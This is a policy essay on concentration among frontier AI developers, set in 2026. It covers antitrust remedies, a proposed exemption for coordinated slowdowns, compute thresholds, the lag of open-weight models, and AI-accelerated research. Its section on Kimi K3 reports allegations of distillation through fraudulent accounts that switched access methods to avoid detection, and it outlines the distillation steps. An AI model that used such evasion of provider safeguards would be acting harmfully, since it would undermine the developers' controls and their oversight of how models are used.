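The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) endorsed only part of the report and stressed that AI could drive growth. Ferguson now chairs the FTC.

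An authority could forbid exclusive deals, stop the investor's model team from seeing the developer's data, or keep the investor off the developer's board. US agencies currently favor such conditions. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes a settlement, connected to a share purchase, that bars the gunmaker Beretta from putting non-independent directors on the board of its rival Sturm, Ruger. In Europe, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years. Enforcers in Europe and the US are also pursuing AI bundling, which means selling an AI product together with one that customers already need.

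Competition-law cases can keep a powerful company from squeezing out its rivals. They don't make training cheaper, so they do more to protect existing developers than to create new ones.

### Utility rules

Governments have often accepted that one company can supply water or electricity most cheaply, and have controlled its prices and terms instead of breaking it up. Vipra and Korinek suggest similar rules for the makers of the most advanced models. Regulators would check that prices were reasonable and that models met standards for safety, privacy and reliability. They would also require disclosure and equal access for customers.

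Prices would be the hard part. In the earlier illustration, a developer with $5 billion of fixed costs and sales of 10^15 tokens pays $0.50 per million tokens to run its model, but $5.50 once it has to recover the fixed costs. If a regulator held the price to $0.50, nobody would pay for research. Utility regulators usually deal with this by calculating how much a company may earn in total:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

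A water company's capital is mostly pipes and pumps, which last for decades. An AI developer invests mainly in research, including many failed experiments, and the resulting model may be out of date within a year. Anthropic spends more than twice as much on research, training and its own use of Claude as on serving customers, and a price regulator would have to decide how much of that spending to count toward the investment on which developers may earn a return. If it counted everything, developers would earn a guaranteed return on each extra dollar of research and have even more reason to race. If it counted little, research would slow down, and the regulator would in effect be setting the pace of AI development.

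An equal-access rule would also conflict with how developers now release risky models. Anthropic first gave a preview of its Mythos model only to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences, and OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A duty to serve everyone alike would need an exception for such cases, and a regulator able to judge whether a developer had limited access out of caution or favouritism. Congress has not adopted utility rules for model developers.

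### Separating cloud and model businesses

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find that the chain of businesses behind AI is concentrated both within and across its layers. One of their remedies is to keep a company that controls one layer from competing with its own customers in the next. Congress imposed a similar rule on railroads in 1906, barring them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A railroad that also sold coal could overcharge rival mines or delay their shipments.

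Under a rule like this for AI, a company that rents out computing power could not own a frontier developer. Google would have to choose between its cloud business and DeepMind, and SpaceX, which rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, would have to choose between that business and SpaceXAI. A weaker rule would let them keep both but require them to offer chips to outside developers on the same terms their own researchers get. That would be less disruptive but much harder to enforce, since Google could claim that its own researchers had ordered first.

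Separation would remove the conflict of interest that worried the FTC's staff, but it probably wouldn't add any producers. DeepMind would become a company like Anthropic, renting chips and looking for investors, without a parent company to fund its research. A strict rule that also banned cloud companies from owning stakes in AI developers would have cut off much of the money that helped OpenAI and Anthropic grow. Separation would help most during a chip shortage like the present one, when chip owners can decide which developers expand.

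Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the US never properly regulated the cloud, search and app-store markets through which AI companies now work.

### Publicly owned computing

A government could instead provide scarce computing power by building data centers and giving universities, hospitals or small companies time on them. The American version is a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which provides computing to researchers. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the funding package for fiscal 2026 included $30 million for it. At the earlier estimate of $250 million for 10^26 operations of pretraining, that would pay for about an eighth of one run. Anthropic spent $30 million on compute roughly every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

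A government would have to spend tens of billions of dollars a year to match the leading developers, but a few billion could pay for a public laboratory that trained models a year or two behind the frontier. The laboratory could publish the training data and code that Chinese open-weight developers generally withhold, and give outside researchers a place to test safety methods. It would not compete for customers who want the best model, but it could teach people who now have few places to learn outside the leading companies. However, a state that owned a developer would have a financial reason to regulate it lightly.

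### More competitors, more racing

If any of these remedies added producers, officials would have more companies to inspect, but the extra work would be limited. Even three times as many frontier models as now would need only four review teams, or eight if each review took 60 days. Finding that many qualified people would be difficult, but the cost would be small compared with the industry's spending.

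The better objection is that more competitors may race harder. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure on the leading developers risks a race to the bottom on safety. Vipra and Korinek suggest that concentration may help, because a large producer bears more of the cost of an accident itself. Suppose that delaying a model for extra tests costs its developer $1.5 billion in lost sales. Suppose also that the delay saves the industry $6 billion in expected accidents, lawsuits and lost trust, shared equally. A developer will delay on its own if

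saving to the industry ÷ number of firms > its own lost sales

With two firms, each saves $3 billion and would choose to wait, but with five, each saves only $1.2 billion and would not wait. In this example the benefit of concentration disappears once there are four firms.

The numbers are invented, but they show why a moderately concentrated market may not be enough. The five American companies with the most computing power are already racing, and Karpf thinks a few companies competing for customers and investors with so little regulation will produce the worst outcomes. The example also leaves out harm to people outside the industry. Even a monopolist would ignore that harm unless the law made it pay, and it would have less to fear from dissatisfied customers.

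A delay is easier to agree on when there are few producers, since each of five companies has to trust only four others. Opponents of monopoly can answer that a government could impose the delay by law, which would bind newcomers as well as the current leaders and make a private agreement unnecessary. One of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also prefers regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers lack the right incentives. Ramzanali and Lenhart would make a new agency responsible for both safety testing and competition. Such an agency could weigh the two openly. At present, the FTC has no duty to consider racing, and CAISI, the government's testing body, has no duty to consider prices.

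Until Congress passes such a law, developers who want to slow down together can only make a private agreement, which may be illegal.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. They treat others, including price fixing and plain agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the court applied the per se rule, a safety justification would be unlikely to save the agreement.

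A safety justification might not help much under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept that competition was the danger. Developers who blamed unsafe models on competition would be making a similar argument. Customers who paid more because of the developers' agreement could also sue, and winning antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

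Holland & Knight suggest a legally safer kind of agreement, in which companies fund safety research together but each sets its own timetable, though this would leave the race as it is. An article on the legal site Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would work only if its rivals responded, and a court could see that response as an illegal agreement.

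Sharing information about threats is less risky, but companies are wary of that too. Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and each American company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service. Pooling that information would help them identify who is responsible. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Just Security quotes his testimony that antitrust concerns had kept the forum's members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

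Company lawyers have also had less guidance since late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that the agencies asked in early 2026 for comments on replacements but have issued none. A company can ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

### The exemption before Congress

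Amodei's September essay mentioned "waivers of antitrust restrictions" as one way to allow coordination. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The most detailed text so far is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in July. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, reports that Google and several safety groups endorsed it. Its House sponsors include Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act.

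The bill covers six kinds of risk, including distillation by hostile states, help with weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. Companies could share information and assistance to deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.

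An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), was narrower in several ways.

| | House amendment, June 2026 | Schiff–Banks bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects when companies plan a delay | Sharing information or assistance to coordinate a strategy | Agreeing on the delay itself |
| Who receives notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
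| Who can ask a court to stop it | Attorney General or FTC | Attorney General |
| Grounds for stopping it | Bad faith, or other unreasonable anticompetitive conduct | Failure to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or a likely overall increase in AI security risks |

A July 13 version of Schiff and Banks's bill, ten days before they introduced it, still had the narrower wording on delays (Congressional Record, 2026). The later wording would only require companies to give notice of a delay, without a waiting period or approval, and the notice would not be public.

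The bill's explicit statement that it does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts applies only to information sharing. A price deal would still fail the exclusive-purpose test. But a delay can raise profits without a price deal, because customers keep paying full price for models that a newer generation would have replaced. Companies could truthfully say that they had agreed on a delay for safety and still profit from it.

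Supporters point to cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Doubts remained, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption. A Just Security article by people who advised the new bill's sponsors argues that guidance alone would again be too weak because it doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

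Many antitrust officials and experts are unconvinced that AI companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance. One said that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse".

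The critics have a good case on information sharing. Companies can exchange the technical signs of an attack without discussing prices, customers or release dates, and updated guidance would probably reassure most of their lawyers. But Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Such coordination carries a legal risk that a meeting with Woodward would not remove.

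Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Congress had not enacted one by early December.

### Trading the exemption for open weights

Under the Manhattan Institute's October proposal, only developers that agreed to publish independently tested open-weight models on a schedule could use the exemption. This condition differs from the one placed on English printers, who received their privileges in return for policing the trade.

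The institute admits that few models would be suitable, partly because they would have to beat the Chinese ones. It cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. To beat them, a developer would have to publish a model at most about half a year old. Another year of the same progress would lower that limit to two to four months. A model that recent is probably still earning its developer a lot of money, and testers would have had little time to find out what people could do with it after removing its safeguards.

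Publishing model weights would also undermine one purpose of the exemption. Developers want to cooperate partly to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models through fraudulent accounts, but companies could distill a model with public weights without such accounts. Withholding the newest models would limit the loss, but Chinese companies could still learn from any published model that outperformed their own.

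An agreed slowdown would create another problem. Suppose each developer had to publish its models six months after their commercial release. If the companies then used the exemption to pause new releases for six months, the weights of their newest models would become public before the pause ended, unless the publication schedule paused too.

The evaluations could also become a loophole. If failing one excused a developer from publishing, a company that wanted to keep its weights private would have little reason to make its model safe enough to pass. Requiring it to release a weaker model instead would close the loophole, but the weaker model might no longer beat the Chinese ones. Lawmakers could require each release to match the best Chinese open model on agreed tests, although developers can train for tests they know in advance.

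Requiring developers to publish a recent model in exchange for an exemption might also keep some of them from cooperating at all. Anthropic, which refused to sign the July letter supporting open weights, might decide that the exemption wasn't worth it, and the others would then lose its help in spotting attacks. The Schiff–Banks exemption would also be available to startups, many of which have no leading model to publish.

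Congress could avoid this by treating the two kinds of cooperation differently. Warnings about attacks protect the public and don't harm customers, so there is little reason to ask companies for anything in return. Agreements to delay models limit what customers can buy, so asking for something in return would be fairer. Requiring open weights would be awkward, for the reason given above. Official approval, a fixed end date and public notice would deal more directly with the risk that companies delay models for their own benefit.

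## How long the frontier stays in few hands

Officials can read, approve and end an agreement among five companies. They could inspect triple the current number of developers, but not hundreds. So the proposals for regulation, open release and competition policy all depend on how many companies can build frontier models in five or ten years.

A handful of companies may go on producing the best models of any year, because the cost of being first keeps rising. But once one company has reached a particular ability, it gets cheaper for everyone else to reach. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings, gives an example from October 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Inspectors at all five leading American companies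 could not have prevented this, because Z.ai is not one of them.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a March 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, forecast that rising costs might produce an oligopoly at the frontier while capabilities spread quickly behind it. It projected that, if trends at the time continued, the cost of training a model to any fixed level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

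Most of that fall came from gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency was doubling every eight to nine months, or improving about 2.7-fold a year. The remaining factor of roughly 1.5 came from chips that did more work per dollar.

Ho and colleagues later estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that algorithmic efficiency alone improves about sixfold a year, more than twice the rate used in the CNAS forecast. Including that forecast's rate of chip improvement would bring the total to about ninefold a year. The table applies these rates to a capability that costs $500 million to train when it first appears.

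| Years after first appearance | Cost falls fourfold a year | Cost falls sixfold a year | Cost falls ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $125 million | $83 million | $56 million |
| 2 | $31 million | $14 million | $6 million |
| 3 | $8 million | $2.3 million | $0.7 million |

At any of these rates, a capability that only a few companies could afford comes within reach of a university department or a criminal group in about three years.

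Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) gives a still faster rate of decline, about 13-fold a year, for the price a user pays to get a given score on a test. In January 2025, answering questions from a PhD-level science exam at 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. This is the price that matters once somebody has published or started selling a model with the capability, but for a developer who has to build one, the training cost matters.

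Training records suggest that the CNAS rate was not too high. Epoch AI estimates the training compute for many of the models it scores, and a few of these estimates show how quickly the compute requirement has dropped.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
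| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 21 months later with less than a sixth of the training compute, which means better methods alone cut the compute needed by at least 2.8-fold a year. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months, with about an eleventh of the compute. By the conversion used earlier, its final training run would have cost around $15 million.

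Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about 86 times less compute, but GPT-5 had already outperformed Grok 4 a month after Grok 4's release, with less than a seventh of its compute. xAI had probably used extra hardware to get what others got from better methods, so part of the 86-fold drop reflects Grok 4's inefficient training. Epoch also labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

The table of falling costs covers only the final training run. Followers also have to pay for some research, though far less than the leaders. MiniMax and Z.ai spent $140 million to $220 million a year on research compute. Many companies could afford that, which explains why there are more followers than leaders. There are still not very many, since a company that can download a nearly equivalent model for free has little reason to spend the money.

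### How far open-weight models trail

For most users, a capability stops being concentrated when someone releases the weights of a model that has it. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a better guide than training cost to how long control lasts, and several groups have measured that lag.

For each day between January 1 and May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It reran the scoring many times on resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the reruns. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the average lag from four months to six.

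Government testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and at CAISI in the United States instead compare single models, and both matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with the closed model it most resembled. Barry did the same for its successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch's cybersecurity index. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the newsletter Interconnects gave a looser judgement based on several rankings. The newest figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

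| Measured by | What was compared | Time | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all areas | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3, overall | Summer 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
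| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general scores | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

These figures don't show a steadily widening lag. Only the two Epoch averages use the same method, and the later one is a month longer. The cybersecurity lag AISI measures had narrowed since 2025. Raschka's December figure of three months does not exceed the average for 2023 to 2025.

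The true lag is probably longer than most of these numbers. In *How far behind are open models?*, it is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones, although some of that difference may come from testers using third-party hosts that run the models badly. The comparisons also leave out the leaders' unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November, the last of which scores well above Claude Fable 5.2. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the Chinese lag to account for unreleased models, bringing it to around nine months.

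There are also signs that Chinese developers have fallen further behind since the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and that American developers have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' outputs. It estimates that the lag could reach nine months. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47. Part of that difference comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse. A large gap in scores could also reflect a lag of three months, if the leaders improved a great deal in that time.

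How long the lag stays short depends on who keeps publishing open-weight models. By Raschka's count, Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag also depends on how much compute the leaders have. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Chinese developers have halved that lead by following closely, for example by buying training data months later at a lower price.

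### Thresholds that stay put and thresholds that move

A law with a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as spending grows. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that the compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers use 40% of it to train models released in 2025 and 2026 and 30% to train those released in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, runs within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute.

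| Threshold | Public models, April 2025 | Forecast total by end of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The yearly number of new models also grows, so a regulator would face more in 2028 than in 2027. The work at 10^26 still looks manageable. If about 30 models pass that level by the start of 2027, as Epoch AI projected, the median forecast implies about 25 more a year for the next two years. Three teams could review them if each model took one team 30 days. The forecast may undercount smaller models, because the database behind it mainly records well-known ones. It may also overstate the workload of any one country's regulator, since models sold only in China fall outside American and European law.

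Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, it would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. This keeps a regulator's workload steady, but who else the law covers then depends on one company's spending. If Grok 4 were the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations, which covers GPT-5. A rival that trained a model ten times larger than Grok 4 would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and exempt GPT-5, although GPT-5 would be as dangerous as before. Developers also couldn't tell where the threshold was, because companies keep their training compute secret.

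Both kinds of threshold assume that the most capable models use the most compute. Anthropic's experience undermines that assumption. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations, and IT之家 reported that many used far fewer. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, who said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its flagship at the time, was also below 10^26 and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic expected later models to be much bigger.

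Anthropic's compute bill has meanwhile grown about fourfold a year. Most of the extra compute evidently went to experiments, staff use and customers. If other developers are similar, the forecast for 10^26 is too high, and a regulator who relies on it will watch a shrinking share of the strongest models.

Kaplan published his figures in response to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Such a limit would have the same problem as a compute threshold. In the numbers IT之家 reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 has a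 lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, so a loss limit that allowed the stronger o3 could still have blocked GPT-4.5.

Kaplan prefers to combine tests of the finished model with other checks, including outside auditors who work inside the company and a waiting period before a new model is used to help build the next one. Testing a model's abilities avoids having to guess them from inputs, but the developer gets the results only after training, when it has already spent the money and has the model on its servers.

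### Duties that still apply below 10^26

Laws with a threshold of 10^26 training operations would not exempt Anthropic entirely, because some duties apply to the company and others to a particular model. Under the pending FRONTIER Act, a single training run above that threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never releases the resulting model. Kaplan's "most" allows for some Claude models above the threshold, and Anthropic already publishes a safety document to comply with California's SB 53.

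| Duty or power in the FRONTIER Act | Attached to | Applies to a large developer with one model above 10^26 | Applies to its models below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Company | Yes | Perhaps, depending on what the framework must cover |
| Yearly outside audit and registration | Company | Yes | Indirectly, through the company |
| Licensed outside verifier, for the largest developers | Company | Yes | Indirectly, through the company |
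| Report with each new frontier model | Model | For that model | No |
| Suspension by the Commerce Secretary | Model | For that model | No |

SB 53 has a similar split. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a framework and a report at each release, but both cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could therefore write a thorough framework, pass its audits, and launch a series of strong models below that threshold without a public report on any of them. A developer that never trained a model above the threshold would have no obligations under either text, however capable its models were.

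Incidents may also fall outside the rules. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left out the Hugging Face break-in, according to IT之家. The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in training cost equals roughly 4 × 10^25 operations today, so it would cover some models that the other two thresholds miss. It would still have missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it will miss more models as chips get cheaper.

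Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers fall to 10^25 operations, the EU's level. McCandlish thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The lower threshold would cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI puts at 3.3 × 10^25, but not Kimi K2.5 or the other leading Chinese open-weight models of early 2026, most of which used less than 6 × 10^24. A threshold low enough to include them would also include many ordinary models, and the regulator might have several hundred to oversee by 2028. A test based on spending is more reliable for the few biggest companies because it doesn't depend on how efficiently they train, while a test of what the model can do makes more sense for everyone else.

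### AI-assisted research and the leaders' advantage

Falling costs help followers only if the leaders' methods reach them. The strongest reason to doubt that this will happen is that leading companies now use their own models to do research, and those models improve with each generation.

Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining whether AI research and development there was speeding up. It saw staff surveys, training compute records and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Benchmark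 scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

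Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Anthropic employees using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since the company as a whole sped up only about twofold, either they overestimate the help or something else, such as waiting for experiments, slows the rest of the work.

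Even well-informed people expected a smaller speedup. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), thezvi recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times as it learned more.

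Using AI for AI research could widen the gap between leaders and followers in two ways. The leaders do their research with models that nobody else has, and they have far more chips to run thousands of agents and the experiments those agents propose. A follower can rent the best public model, and METR's tests show that public models are getting better at research too (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But the follower rents that model some months after the leader had something stronger, and pays the leader's price.

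Suppose open-weight developers were four months behind the leaders in October 2025 and kept to their old pace while the leaders doubled theirs. The lag would stay at four months until February 2026, because the followers would still be matching what the leaders did before speeding up. It would then grow by half a month every month, reaching nine months by December 2026. If the leaders had sped up only 1.4-fold, the lag would be about seven months by then.

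Raschka puts the gap at about three months for December 2026, and no general measure in the table above exceeds six months. So followers have apparently sped up as well, by using rented models or copying the leaders' methods and outputs. The comparison may also miss much of the acceleration, because the leaders' fastest gains are in models they have not released. Both explanations are probably true to some degree. The advantage has not yet concentrated the frontier in one company, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models are still roughly level.

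The spread of capabilities may slow later even if it hasn't yet. CNAS warned in 2024 that its forecast relied on algorithmic improvements staying widely available, and that some companies had begun to withhold them. Anthropic said its cuts to METR's report removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The more research AI systems do inside a company, the fewer people know how the results came about and can take that knowledge to a rival or publish it.

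## Whether national rules hold when developers abroad publish their models

American companies can keep their methods secret, and Congress can make rules for them, but neither stops a developer in China from publishing a strong model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it would publish such a model, Kimi K3. Within a week US officials had accused the company of theft and threatened sanctions. By October China's government had proposed controls that could apply to K3's successors.

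### How good Kimi K3 was

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, the visible part of websites and apps. No Chinese model had done that before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The leaderboard ranks models by asking people which of two results they prefer, and it uses the Elo rating system from chess. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives K3 a rating of 1,678 and Fable 5 a rating of 1,634. On the usual Elo formula, the expected share of wins is

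1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400))

so a lead of 44 points means that people would prefer K3's work about 56% of the time.

K3 did less well on broader measures. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, fourth-best in the world, and that Moonshot's own technical report put it a little behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the earlier scores, where K3 matched both models at command-line work but trailed them in research physics. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on launch day that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 does real work.

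Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights by July 27. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that they came with a technical report, fast code for part of the model's calculations, a library for passing data between chips, and tools for running AI agents at scale. Moonshot claims that its new architecture delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. If so, leading developers can copy the improvement, because the weights and the report reveal the design.

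Governments therefore had 11 days between the announcement and the promised release. An American agency could do little in that time because no US law gave it the power to test a Chinese company's model or delay its publication.

### What the White House alleged

On July 22 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in a post on X of using Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3. He said Moonshot did this through an internal platform that kept switching its method of access to avoid detection (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, and had used more GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. The US bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies, and a government memo reaffirmed the ban in May (*Moonshot used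 banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026).

Kratsios said the government had information to support this, but that week's press reports include only his description of it. Moonshot had not responded by July 23. China's government has rejected similar accusations before, crediting Chinese research, investment and international cooperation.

The timing makes it doubtful that Fable was K3's main source. The Commerce Department's order kept Fable 5 offline from June 12, days after its release, until July 1. Moonshot would have had a few days in June and two weeks in July to collect Fable's answers. Pretraining a model the size of K3 takes far longer than that, so Fable could only have contributed to the last stage of training.

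An older accusation more plausibly explains K3's skills. Anthropic had said that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude models, targeting abilities such as coding, data analysis and computer control. Anthropic is a good witness because it can see its own account records, but it competes with Moonshot and has not let outsiders check all of those records.

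### How distillation saves money

A follower that wants to distil a leader's model, and so train its own on the leader's outputs, would typically work like this:

1. It pretrains its own model, as any developer must, until the model writes fluent text and code.
2. It collects tasks that call for the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs or analysing a spreadsheet.
3. It sends the tasks to the leader's model and saves the answers, with the intermediate steps if it can get them.
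4. It throws out answers that fail a check. Code has to pass tests, for example.
5. It trains its own model on the rest, adjusting the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the saved answers.
6. It tests the result and collects more answers for the skills that are still weak.

Training in the fifth step reduces a number called the loss:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

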